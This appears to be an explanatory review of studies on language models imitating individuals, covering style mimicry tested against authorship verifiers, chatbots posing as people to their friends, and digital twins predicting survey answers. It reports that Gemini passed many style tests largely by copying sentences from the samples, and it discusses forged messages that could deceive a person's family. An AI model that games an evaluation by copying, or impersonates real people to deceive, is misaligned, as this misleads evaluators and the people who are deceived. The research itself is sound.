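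Researchers tried four prompts for getting GPT-4o to imitate a person's writing style. The simplest was a single sentence of instruction. In the second, GPT-4o first wrote detailed instructions for itself. The third was an instruction to act as an expert mimic, with a list of features to copy, such as punctuation, rare words and typing errors. In the most elaborate, GPT-4o proposed three plans and voted for one, then wrote five drafts and voted again. Six established authorship verifiers, including LUAR, rejected most of the imitations, although one of the six was often close to undecided. None of the other three prompts did consistently better than the single sentence.

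Some of the verifiers rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by the wrong person. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for the imitations. Wang and colleagues had also used Enron emails but got nearly the opposite result. Zeng and Nini point out that the earlier verifiers were custom-built rather than established forensic methods. The summaries probably also mattered, because they gave each imitation the content of a real email by its target.

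Of the three evaluations, Gupta and Ishihara's, run at the turn of 2026, tested the newest models. They gave each model three reviews by an Amazon reviewer, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a new review in a product category that the samples didn't cover. In one prompt they asked only for the same style, and in the other they mentioned sentence rhythm, vocabulary and tone, and forbade copying. The 100 reviewers were the most consistent writers in the collection, which should have made them easier to imitate.

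| Model | Imitations that passed as the reviewer's |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini did best mainly by copying. With the simple prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched a sentence in the samples, and with the prompt that forbade copying, 690 did. Comparing one half of each reviewer's own reviews with the other half gave only 58 exact matches. In one near-copy, which a check on style alone would have counted as skilful imitation, Gemini kept a complaint about a kitchen appliance almost word for word but replaced "the Proctor-Silex" with "the off-brand torture device".

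All three evaluations found that personal, informal writing is hard to imitate from a few samples. The two later ones also suggest why. People repeat themselves, and most models don't repeat them enough. GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary than their targets' real messages, whichever prompt it received. Apart from Gemini, the models in the Amazon test generally reused fewer of a reviewer's phrases than the reviewer did from one review to the next. (The ban on copying may have contributed to this.)

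### The model's own accent, more samples and newer models

A failed imitation could mean that a model learned nothing about the person, or that its own writing habits overrode what it had learned. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) separated these possibilities using 50 bloggers and two open models with 32 billion weights each. On LUAR, the study's measure of similarity, two sets of posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 on average, and sets by two different bloggers scored 0.626. Imitations by the main model, Qwen 3, scored only about 0.50 against the blogger they were imitating, so they were less similar to that blogger's posts than another blogger's posts typically were.

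As a control, Sawant also compared the imitations with the wrong blogger's real posts. The average similarity was 0.459, down from 0.497 with the right blogger's posts. A comparison with the right blogger would score higher than one with the wrong blogger about 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model had therefore picked up something about its targets, although some of it may have been subject matter, because each prompt contained a summary of a post by the target. When the imitations were compared only with one another, two imitations of the same blogger would score higher than two of different bloggers 92% of the time. This suggests that the model imitated each of the 50 bloggers differently, but that its own style showed through in all the imitations.

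Wang and colleagues varied the number of writing samples given to a model from two to ten, and the imitations' scores barely changed. Choosing samples on the same topic as the text to be written made the imitations worse. For emails, a classifier placed the right person among its top five candidates for only 36% of these imitations, down from 69%. Samples on one topic may show too little of how a person's style varies.

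The quality of the samples matters more than their number. In the Amazon test, people were easier to imitate when their own reviews were similar to one another, and this relationship was statistically significant for five of the six models. How much a person's style differed from everyone else's had no reliable effect. A writer with an unusual but inconsistent style may therefore be harder to impersonate than one with an ordinary, consistent style.

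It is harder to tell whether newer models imitate better, because the evaluations used different genres and verifiers. The models of early 2026 did poorly even with unusually consistent writers, and GPT 5.2 Pro passed no more often than GPT 5.2. None of the three evaluations includes the strongest models of December 2026. Those models still have strong habits of their own when not asked to imitate anyone. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news and opinion pieces, and Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the company behind 99.8% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It and two other models associated Claude with spaces around dashes, GPT with leaving out the Oxford comma, and Gemini with mixing curly and straight quotation marks. To imitate a person, a model has to suppress such habits as well as pick up that person's. Testing the newest models on private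 individuals, with a check for copying, would show whether they can do this.

### Fine-tuning on one author's works

Fine-tuning goes further than prompting because it changes the model's weights. Developers continue training the model on one author's works, and it can absorb habits that nobody has noticed or described. Even a small network trained from scratch on one author can capture a good deal of that author's style. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* trained a separate GPT-2 model on each author's works, and the results supported R. P. Thompson's authorship of the fifteenth Oz book, which originally carried L. Frank Baum's name.

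*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the best comparison of prompting and fine-tuning. In the study, 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the passage. Readers then saw a real passage by the author and chose which of two unlabelled imitations, one by a human and one by a model, captured the style better.

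When the models had only the prompt, readers with creative-writing training strongly preferred the human imitations, and ordinary college-educated readers had no clear preference. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, the readers with writing training chose the model's version about 74% of the time and the ordinary readers about 80%. Fine-tuning and generation cost a median of $81 per author, and the results were no better for authors who had written more. The model's passages shared little exact wording with the originals, so the kind of copying Gemini did cannot explain these results.

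An AI detector called Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning had evidently removed most of the usual chatbot style, including its clichés. The study doesn't show that the author's own small habits replaced it, because the readers compared the model with other imitators rather than with the author, and Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test the passages with an authorship verifier.

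Later work on fine-tuning is mixed. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), scores for writing style and narrative voice rose almost to the maximum after fine-tuning, but an automated judge assigned them. Sawant's results are a reason to distrust such judges. When his model worked from a written description of a blogger's style, a judge found 54% of the blogger's typical traits in the imitations, but only 43% in the blogger's real posts. LUAR scores showed no corresponding improvement. The judge checked for the kind of trait that a language model puts into a description, and the imitator had followed such a description.

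*LITERARYBIGFIVE* (2026) found a smaller advantage for fine-tuning when people judged the results. Training only a small number of added weights scored 49.5 against 42.5 for prompting with samples on Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and 57.2 against 54.5 on *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The advantage may be smaller because this method is less effective than full training on an author's complete works.

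Fine-tuning can clearly produce imitations that readers judge better, but its effect on verifiers remains uncertain. Gupta and Ishihara do, however, cite work by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which more strategic attacks with open models fooled verifiers in up to 78% of cases.

### What readers notice and what verifiers count

An imitator who copies a noticeable feature of someone's writing but misses how that person uses it can fool readers but not forensic linguists. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife, Debbie, on a trip around the world, and for almost three years he emailed her family and friends in her name. Zeng and Nini recount that he had noticed she often used semicolons, so he used them too. The forensic linguists on the case found that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she did.

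Most of what a verifier measures is even less noticeable. In the worked example, A writes "but" 7 times per 1,000 words and the average person writes it 5 times. In a 400-word email, that averages 2.8 uses against 2, a difference that no reader would notice and that often wouldn't appear at all. Such a difference is weak evidence by itself, but a verifier can combine hundreds of them.

Readers attend to other things. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), lay readers explained their choices mostly in terms of flow, clarity and emotional effect, while creative-writing experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. In the 2025 experiment, ordinary readers of the prompted imitations agreed with one another about style hardly more than chance would predict (0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while trained readers reached 0.58. None of these readers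 had to know the author personally, so they were judging the prose and not whether it sounded like someone they knew.

Chatbots imitate the stylistic features that readers notice well, but do poorly on the ones that verifiers count. A writer's small habits are also easily lost when chatbots revise a text. When three chatbots revised personal narratives for *Voice Under Revision* (2026), function words and vocabulary changed most, and the texts became more alike. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) describes earlier work in which Burrows' Delta placed texts by language models in tight clusters, apart from more varied human creative writing, even though readers find it increasingly hard to tell the two apart.

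A forged message could fool the family of the person it imitates even if a verifier would reject it. The three evaluations of ordinary writers didn't include human readers, and Gupta and Ishihara warn that even their less successful models might write well enough to deceive people who aren't reading closely.

### Is style only the surface?

Many sociolinguists would say that style is part of what makes a speaker who she is, rather than a surface with the person behind it. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona" for a social type that a speaker creates through repeated choices of language. With each remark, a speaker evaluates something, expresses some degree of feeling or certainty, and becomes socially closer to the listener or more distant. Over time these stances form a recognisable style. On this view, constant hedging and apologising help create a speaker's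 anxious persona, rather than express one that exists apart from her words.

Konnelly and colleagues tested two ways of prompting models to simulate customers with names like Anxious Inquirer and Frustrated Complainer. Some prompts described the customer's personality with adjectives and example phrases. Others specified how often the customer should hedge, ask questions, use capitals and so on, with rules for turning those choices into behaviour. They compared the resulting conversations by their short sequences of characters. The second kind of prompt made the customers easier to tell apart for most of the models tested. It helped GPT-5 mini most and had little effect on the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, so following a style doesn't depend only on general ability. More accurate personas didn't necessarily sound more natural.

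The objection is right about the social side of a person. Someone's friends know her partly as the one who never quite commits to an opinion, and an imitation that reproduces this captures something real about her. Some stances also involve much more than wording. The Frustrated Complainer blames the company, while the Anxious Inquirer blames herself, and a habit of blaming companies would help predict what a customer does next as well as how she writes.

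But many people share a social type. Anxious inquirers, for example, disagree with one another about politics, money and medicine. The measures also leave out the most informative part of a stance, which is whom a customer blames and for what. Konnelly and colleagues measured features such as hedges, politeness markers, message length and the overall tone of the words.

The design of the other tests shows the same limitation. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o express one fixed message in many people's styles, so even perfect imitation would have made some people appear to say something they never would. Wang and colleagues, like Sawant, gave their models summaries of what the person had written, so the models didn't have to work out what that person would think. In the Amazon test, the model had to supply the opinions, but Gupta and Ishihara scored the reviews on style and copied wording, without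 checking whether the reviewer would have liked the product.

A forger who used function words exactly as the retired nurse does could therefore write a letter supporting the vaccine mandate she opposes, and a verifier that masks content words would accept it as hers. Failing a style test also does not show that a model has misunderstood her beliefs. A model that had worked out why she distrusts drug manufacturers might correctly predict her views on the mandate and the free hospital equipment, but report them in prose that any verifier would recognise as a chatbot's.

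## Imitating a person in conversation with people who know them

An authorship verifier can only compare the letter forged in the nurse's name with her other writing, but her sister would notice at once that supporting the mandate is unlike her. The sister knows the nurse's opinions, what happened on the ward, and how the nurse reacts when someone teases her about it. In a conversation, the sister can also choose what to ask next. A stranger can judge only whether the replies sound human, or at most whether they suit someone of that age and job.

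Chatbots can often pass as human with strangers. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5, prompted to play a character, for the human in 73% of games. Three studies of imitations of specific people found that friends are harder to fool. All three used models from 2024, so the strongest models of December 2026 might do better.

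### Building an imitation from a message archive

People who text a lot leave behind years of dialogue, which shows how they respond to others as well as how they write. To build an imitation, a developer first exports the messages, removes links and automatic notifications, and splits the history into conversations. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) split the history at every gap of more than six hours.

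Builders can fine-tune a model on the archive. Each of the person's replies becomes a training example, with the conversation up to that point as the input and the person's actual words as the target. If the nurse's sister once asked her whether she was getting a booster and the nurse wrote "hm. ask me after lunch", training makes that reply more probable after that question. Thousands of such examples teach the model the usual length, tone and spelling of her replies. Builders often keep costs low by training only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Shi and colleagues spent less than $5 per model on computing.

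Retrieval adds text from the archive to the model's prompt without changing the model's weights. A program first splits the archive into segments, and an encoder turns each segment into a list of numbers. During a chat, the program encodes the latest messages the same way and adds the segments with the most similar lists to the prompt. If the sister asks about the vaccine mandate, the program might add an old message in which the nurse complained about a vaccine manufacturer.

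Shi and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval often produced disjointed or outdated memories, so they built a memory system with three levels. A language model first summarises conversations as dated memories, then combines related memories, then writes general statements about the results. For example, memories of several tournaments might be grouped under "competitive quiz bowl from 2018 to 2020". During a chat, a second model reads the general statements, chooses the relevant ones and looks up the details beneath them.

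A written profile can supply information that the messages leave out. For *Who are you?*, the lead author, who was also the person imitated, took a 120-question personality test, described his writing habits and wrote a 2,400-word autobiography. He often writes "ok2", Indonesian slang that the model treated as a typing error until he explained it in the description of his habits.

### Three-minute chats with friends and family

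Shi and colleagues imitated 12 people and recruited 114 participants who knew them. Participants chatted by text for three minutes, then decided whether their partner was the person they knew or an AI, and rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). Some chats began with a general topic, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others with a personal one, such as a favourite holiday.

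| Partner | Judged human | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 13% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 replies, with memory | 25% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 replies, with memory | 35% | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on about 13,000 replies, no memory | 42% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
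| The same, with memory | 44% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| The real person | 71% | 4.4 | 5.1 |

In three-minute chats, sounding like the person mattered more than having a record of their life. Participants mistook real people for AIs in 29% of chats, so a perfect imitation would score about 71%. The prompted models had the memory system and a sample chat to copy, but participants found them too polished and enthusiastic. Llama, with 8 billion weights, did much better after fine-tuning, even without the memory system. Adding memory raised its score by only two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

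One participant asked the fine-tuned Llama without memory about its first expensive purchase. It described a camera and a past interest in photography that the participant couldn't remember their friend having. The participant still judged it human, with a rating of 6 out of 7. Friends know they don't know everything about one another, so they can explain away an invented detail. Accuracy may matter even less to people who want to believe in an imitation. A small study described in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) suggests that emotional fit may be what makes chatbots of dead relatives feel real.

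Participants caught the imitations most reliably by asking about the present, such as where the partner was or what they thought of the recent Super Bowl halftime show. These questions reveal a machine but don't test how well it models the friend. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) recommends asking judges separately whether they are talking to a machine, whether it is a bad imitation of the target, and whether it is drifting away from the target, because a single verdict of "AI" could mean any of these. It also finds no published study in which judges talked to an imitation for weeks or months, which would give contradictions more time to appear.

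Friends and even siblings struggled to detect an imitation of someone they seldom texted. The only two significant predictors of evaluators' accuracy were how often they texted the person and how much experience they had with AI. Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties, and some imitated people had only two evaluators.

### The same test with strangers and acquaintances

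*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of judge directly. One volunteer contributed 72,652 private messages spanning about ten years. Guo and colleagues used them to build five imitations with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One used fine-tuning, one used retrieval, one used a memory system, and the other two combined fine-tuning with either retrieval or memory.

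The volunteer and the imitations each replied to 60 prompts, half of them everyday chat and half about personal opinions. Judges then ranked the six replies to each prompt by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a basic profile.

The strangers preferred the replies of the memory system without fine-tuning to the volunteer's own, by a margin far larger than chance would explain. The friends most often ranked the volunteer's real replies first, significantly ahead of the best imitation, and ranked the two systems without fine-tuning lowest. A reply can therefore seem very plausible for someone with the volunteer's education and career but sound wrong to people who know them.

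Individual replies could still fool the friends, who could not ask follow-up questions, so this was an easier test than a conversation. The significance tests also treat the rankings as independent, although only seven friends made all of them. Every result concerns the same volunteer.

### The Personal Imitation Game

A good imitation might be no more convincing than a friend trying to sound like the person. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this with a game for three players who know one another. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two anonymous players. One is the target and behaves naturally, while the other impersonates the target, and the interrogator must say which is which.

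The game was first played by people only, in ten groups of three. Interrogators identified the target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is too close to chance to show that they could tell the target from the impersonator. They were still confident, averaging 86% when they were right and 72% when they were wrong. Closeness may help the impersonator as much as the interrogator, since interrogators were wrong in every round in the group with the closest relationships but right in every round in the next two closest groups.

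In interviews afterwards, the players described three kinds of cue:

- **Style:** word choice, punctuation, typing errors and emojis.
- **Personality:** signs of traits such as diligence, sociability or humour.
- **Biography:** facts such as a degree subject or a knowledge of football.

Most groups relied on word choice, spelling and typing habits, conscientiousness and extraversion. They rarely mentioned values and preferences, probably in part because the players had to plan how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or defuse a bomb, and the rules banned unrelated personal questions. The game therefore excludes much of what makes friends hard to fool.

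For the second study, Wellyanto and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, without fine-tuning, to imitate the lead author. Each prompt contained his written profile and the 50 most relevant segments from an archive of 434,085 messages. Twenty of his friends played without knowing an AI was involved. In one round, the system took the author's place while a friend impersonated him, and interrogators chose the system over the friend in 7 of 10 games. In another, the system played against the author himself, and interrogators chose the author in 13 of 20 games.

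Neither result differs reliably from chance. A fair coin lands heads at least 7 times in 10 about 17% of the time, and at least 13 times in 20 about 13% of the time. But this doesn't show that the system was as convincing as the author, because the second result is compatible with friends picking the real author anywhere from 43% to 82% of the time. They would have had to pick him in at least 15 of the 20 games to reach conventional significance. Friends who could recognise him 70% of the time would do that in only about 42% of such studies.

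The design makes the two results hard to compare. The author had to answer two chats at once when he played against the system, and by then both friends in each group had already seen its messages. Wellyanto and colleagues also didn't test Gemini without the archive or the profile, so its general ability to chat might explain much of its success.

The friends' comments show more clearly what the system missed. It overused the author's emojis, and it wrote "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, although he usually saves it for the end. One friend said he would have been more proactive. Another called the system incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't respond, because the author "would've pushed back". Predicting that reaction requires knowing more about him than his vocabulary. The model had been told to stay on topic, which may be part of the reason it didn't argue.

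### Style in the weights, opinions in the archive

Guo and colleagues report that fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while retrieval or memory helped more with questions about opinions. When asked whether it preferred big or small cities, the fine-tuned model said that both had their appeal. The two systems that combined the methods chose big cities, as the volunteer had. Across all prompts, friends ranked fine-tuning with retrieval above fine-tuning alone 61% of the time and above retrieval alone 69% of the time.

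*IMPersona* suggests a similar trade-off. Adding memory to the fully fine-tuned Llama raised its rating on personal topics from 3.5 to 4.2 but lowered its rating on general topics from 3.5 to 3.2, because it sometimes brought up remembered details where they didn't belong. Neither change is large compared with its margin of error. Guo and colleagues' significance tests compare the methods across all prompts together, not separately for chat and opinions. The trade-off is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest.

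Fine-tuning should capture a person's style more readily than their opinions, because every message in an archive contains evidence of style, while perhaps three in ten years mention whether they would like to live in a small town. Fine-tuning trains on all the messages, so it learns mostly what they have in common, but retrieval can find the three relevant ones. If this is right, the trade-off is a matter of degree, and a larger adapter than the very small one Guo and colleagues trained might also absorb more opinions.

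The trade-off suggests that "the person" in such a system is spread across several parts. Habits of phrasing are in the adapter, while opinions and memories are mostly in a searchable file outside the model. The general knowledge of people that connects them comes from the original model and is the same no matter whom the system imitates.

Even the part in the weights may be less personal than it looks. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, trained a separate adapter for each of 150 people on web pages from that person's search history. Each adapter predicted unseen pages from its own person's history better than pages from other people's, so it had learned something individual. But on a general knowledge quiz, the adapters improved the model's knowledge without improving its ability to pick the answers their own people had picked. When someone had answered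 wrongly, their adapter made the model less likely to give that wrong answer. The model was tiny, and people don't remember everything they read, but the experiment shows that an adapter can fit the pages in a person's history without reproducing what the person knows.

Retrieved facts are not an internal model of the person either, because they are text in a prompt, and replacing that text changes whom the model imitates. An early version of Wellyanto and colleagues' system that could retrieve only the author's WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, was polite and reserved. A version with only his Tinder messages was aggressively flirtatious. The author can presumably be both and knows when each is appropriate, but each version matched the messages it received.

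In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built digital twins of 710 people, had each twin read the transcript of a video call between its owner and a stranger, and asked how much it liked the stranger. The twins' ratings correlated with their owners' real ratings at about 0.24. Telling each twin its owner's average rating from earlier calls raised the correlation slightly, to 0.28. As a control, the researchers gave each twin someone else's average, and the correlation fell to almost zero (0.005). The twins followed the number they were given instead of weighing it against everything else they had read about their owners and the call.

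A language model could still use retrieved text to model the person. If the nurse's sister asks the imitation whether a hospital should accept free equipment from a manufacturer, a search for similar messages may find only the nurse's remarks about hospital budgets. If the search also finds her account of the ward, a capable language model might connect the two and predict that she would be suspicious of the offer. Its activations might then briefly represent her distrust and what follows from it. But if the archive contained a message in which the nurse had already refused such a gift, the model could give the same answer by paraphrasing that message, and her sister couldn't tell which method it had used.

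## How well digital twins predict one person's survey answers

Surveys allow a stricter test than a chat does, because researchers can withhold a person's answer from the model and then check the model's guess against it. They can do this for hundreds of questions and a thousand people.

### How researchers build a twin

Researchers make most digital twins by prompting a language model, without training it further. The prompt contains everything known about a person, an instruction to answer as that person would, and a new question with its response options. A program then compares the model's reply with the person's real answer.

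The personal data can be an interview. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Its script, taken from an earlier sociological project, starts with the person's life story and moves on to subjects such as work, religion, race and politics. The interviewer also improvised about 80 follow-up questions per interview, and the average participant said about 6,500 words.

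Participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Comparing the two rounds showed how often people give the same answer twice.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, used questionnaires instead. Their public dataset, Twin-2K-500, contains 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions, which took each person almost two and a half hours over four sessions. More than half the questions measure personality. The others cover cognitive ability, economic preferences, demographics, prices and classic experiments on biased reasoning. In a first test, twins built from these answers were 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers,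 but they reproduced only about half the experimental effects found in the human participants.

### Predicting the General Social Survey

The first version of the interview study, from 2024, used GPT-4o and reported that twins predicted GSS answers 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own. In the latest version, Park and colleagues rebuilt the twins with Claude Opus 5.5. They dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, scored the remaining 150, and counted only exact matches as correct. Twins that received a person's survey answers were not given the answer to the question they were predicting.

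| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Relative to people's own consistency, the interview twins score 88% and the combined twins 92%. But giving everyone the most common answer would already score about 75%, so it is fairer to measure from there. The interview twins closed half of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and the combined twins closed two thirds.

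Most of the benefit came from the content of the interviews rather than the way people spoke. When the researchers replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. When they deleted 80% of each interview at random, accuracy was still 67.1%. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Making such connections seems to require a language model, since a conventional classifier given an encoder's numerical representation of each transcript got only 61.6% right.

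The twins also captured more than a person's demographic group. When a twin with interview or survey data gave a different answer from a twin that had only the person's age, gender, race, party and ideology, the better-informed twin was right 59–64% of the time and the demographic twin 24–27%. The nurse's view of the vaccine mandate, which differs from her party's, is the kind of answer that only the better-informed twin could get right.

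Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They had collected the data and done the first analyses before founding it.

### The Columbia mega-study

The GSS is decades old, and models may have learned from their training text how various kinds of people answer it. Peng, Brucks and colleagues therefore tested twins on new material in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (2026). The team, based mostly at Columbia University, ran 19 studies with 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel and registered the plans in advance. The studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation, and some used unpublished materials. Together they measured 164 outcomes, such as a person's willingness to share a particular article. GPT-4.1 twins, each given about 128,000 characters of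 one person's earlier answers, then took the same studies.

Accuracy in this study means closeness, so the figures are not comparable with the exact matches in the GSS table:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance between twin and person}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Random answers also score well on this measure. If the person answered 4, a random choice on average misses by 1.7 points and scores 0.71.

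The second measure was correlation. For each outcome, the researchers checked whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers, then averaged the correlations across outcomes.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
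| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Nearly all the improvement over random answers came from the model's general expectations about how people respond. Adding everything known about a person raised accuracy by 0.014. Demographics alone gave almost all of that gain, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Personal data improved correlation more, but the resulting 0.197 is weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. A summary a tenth as long worked about as well as the full data. It gave personality scores as percentiles instead of listing every answer.

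Twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' average answer differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations, so a whole panel of twins estimates a population average about as accurately as a survey of ten people.

Using a different model did not help much. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's data. The best result, a correlation of 0.232, came from ordinary GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers set to zero. The tests did not include the strongest models of December 2026.

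Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) had already reported the main figures in a preprint, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, but interpreted them more hopefully. In its abstract, they called the correlation "seemingly low" but emphasised that it beat traditional machine-learning benchmarks. They also described the twins' accuracy as "no higher" than that of demographic personas. The published abstract instead describes the twins as "only modestly more accurate" than the base model, which is the same GPT-4.1 without personal data. The published version also corrects for testing many outcomes at once, which reduces the number of outcomes with a significantly positive correlation from 128 to 97.

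### Why accuracy and correlation diverge

In one study, people reported how much they felt a lack of control. Giving their digital twins full personal data instead of demographics raised the correlation between predicted and actual answers from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people with similar demographics, one of whom answers 2 on a 7-point scale and the other 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with full data might answer 3 and 5. Each prediction is one point off in both cases, so accuracy is the same, but the twins with full data put the two people in the right order. An error that is the same for everyone lowers accuracy but doesn't affect correlation.

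Greater variety among the twins can also cancel out the benefit of personal data. If we measure answers in units of people's own standard deviation, the average squared distance between twins and people is:

$$\text{error} = b^2 + 1 + s^2 - 2rs$$

Here *b* is the difference between the twins' average answer and people's, *s* is the spread of the twins' answers relative to people's, and *r* is the correlation. Personal data raises *r*, which reduces the error, but it also makes twins differ more from one another, which increases *s*. Suppose that *b* is zero, that demographic twins vary 0.4 times as much as people, and that full twins vary 0.5 times as much. With the average correlations from the mega-study, the errors are:

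- demographics: 1 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.145 × 0.4 = 1.04
- full data: 1 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.197 × 0.5 = 1.05

The full twins are better at telling people apart, yet no closer to their answers. (The study's accuracy measure uses plain distances instead of squared ones, but the same trade-off applies.)

The error is smallest when the twins' spread relative to people's (*s*) equals the correlation (*r*). At a correlation of 0.2, the best possible twins would vary only a fifth as much as people do, because predictions based on little information should stay near the middle. A narrow spread is therefore not a fault in itself. Peng and colleagues propose a human-like spread as a benchmark for progress, but at a correlation of 0.2, matching the human spread would raise the error from 0.96 to 1.6. In the GSS data, a conventional machine-learning model's predictions varied 0.85 times as much as people's answers,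 about the same as the predictions of twins given interviews or survey answers (0.83–0.87).

Accuracy scores can also make a real improvement look negligible. For the question about control, accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907, but the average error fell by 14%, from 0.108 to 0.093 of the scale.

### Correlating across questions or across people

Researchers can correlate twins' answers with people's answers across questions for each person, or across people for each question. Suppose most people rate the importance of family at about 6, career at about 4 and fame at about 2. A program that answers 6, 4 and 2 for everyone will correlate strongly with almost any individual across the three questions, but it gives no information about who cares more than others about fame. To test whether twins capture such differences, researchers must correlate across people, one question at a time.

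Park and colleagues report both kinds for the same interview twins:

| Measure | Twins, across questions | People's retest, across questions | Twins, across people | People's retest, across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five personality traits | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Five economic games | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

For the games, the scoring method changes which twins look better. Twins given only demographics scored 0.56 across questions, ahead of the interview twins, but 0.04 across people. They predicted which games make players generous in general, but had almost no ability to predict which players are generous.

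Peng and colleagues point out that the 2024 interview study correlated across questions, while theirs correlated across people. This makes the earlier study's correlations look much better than theirs, but its twins built from both interviews and surveys also predicted individual differences better on the GSS than the Columbia twins did in new experiments. On GSS questions with ordered answers, those twins reached a correlation of 0.64 across people, compared with 0.76 when people answered the questions again themselves. Both figures are estimates for the attitudes underlying the answers, which tend to be higher than ordinary correlations.

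### A German panel and the choice of questions

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, June 2026) suggests that how well digital twins predict a person's answers depends heavily on the kind of question. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed people for 41 years and was not designed for making twins. It recorded more than 900 answers per person in 2023 alone. They used three open models and tested the twins on 183 questions withheld from the prompts. They varied the amount of data, its format and whether the model reasoned before answering, and collected over 2.1 million answers.

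The best accuracy, measured by how close predictions were to the real answers, was 78.8% with Gemma 4. The best correlation across people was 0.590 with Qwen 3. Both results came from prompts containing all the available data as a record of past questions and answers, with reasoning switched on. When all the data was included, this record gave more accurate answers than a written summary of the person. Reasoning raised the correlation without changing accuracy. More data always helped, but most of the benefit came from the first three quarters.

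A correlation of 0.590 is three times the mega-study's average. The most likely explanation is that a household panel asks about topics such as work, family and the use of time, where one answer often narrows down another. If the nurse has said that she is retired, a model can infer a good deal about her working hours and income. Her earlier answers would help it much less in predicting whether she would share an unfamiliar news article. Similarly, the method behind the American interview twins worked well on the GSS but hardly worked on the economic games.

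### How much a conventional model would need

Low correlations might mean that language models use personal data badly, or that the data contain little relevant information. To find out which, Peng and colleagues trained a separate XGBoost model, a standard machine-learning model, for each of the 106 outcomes with the largest samples. Each model received the same personal data as the twins, plus other participants' answers to the question it had to predict.

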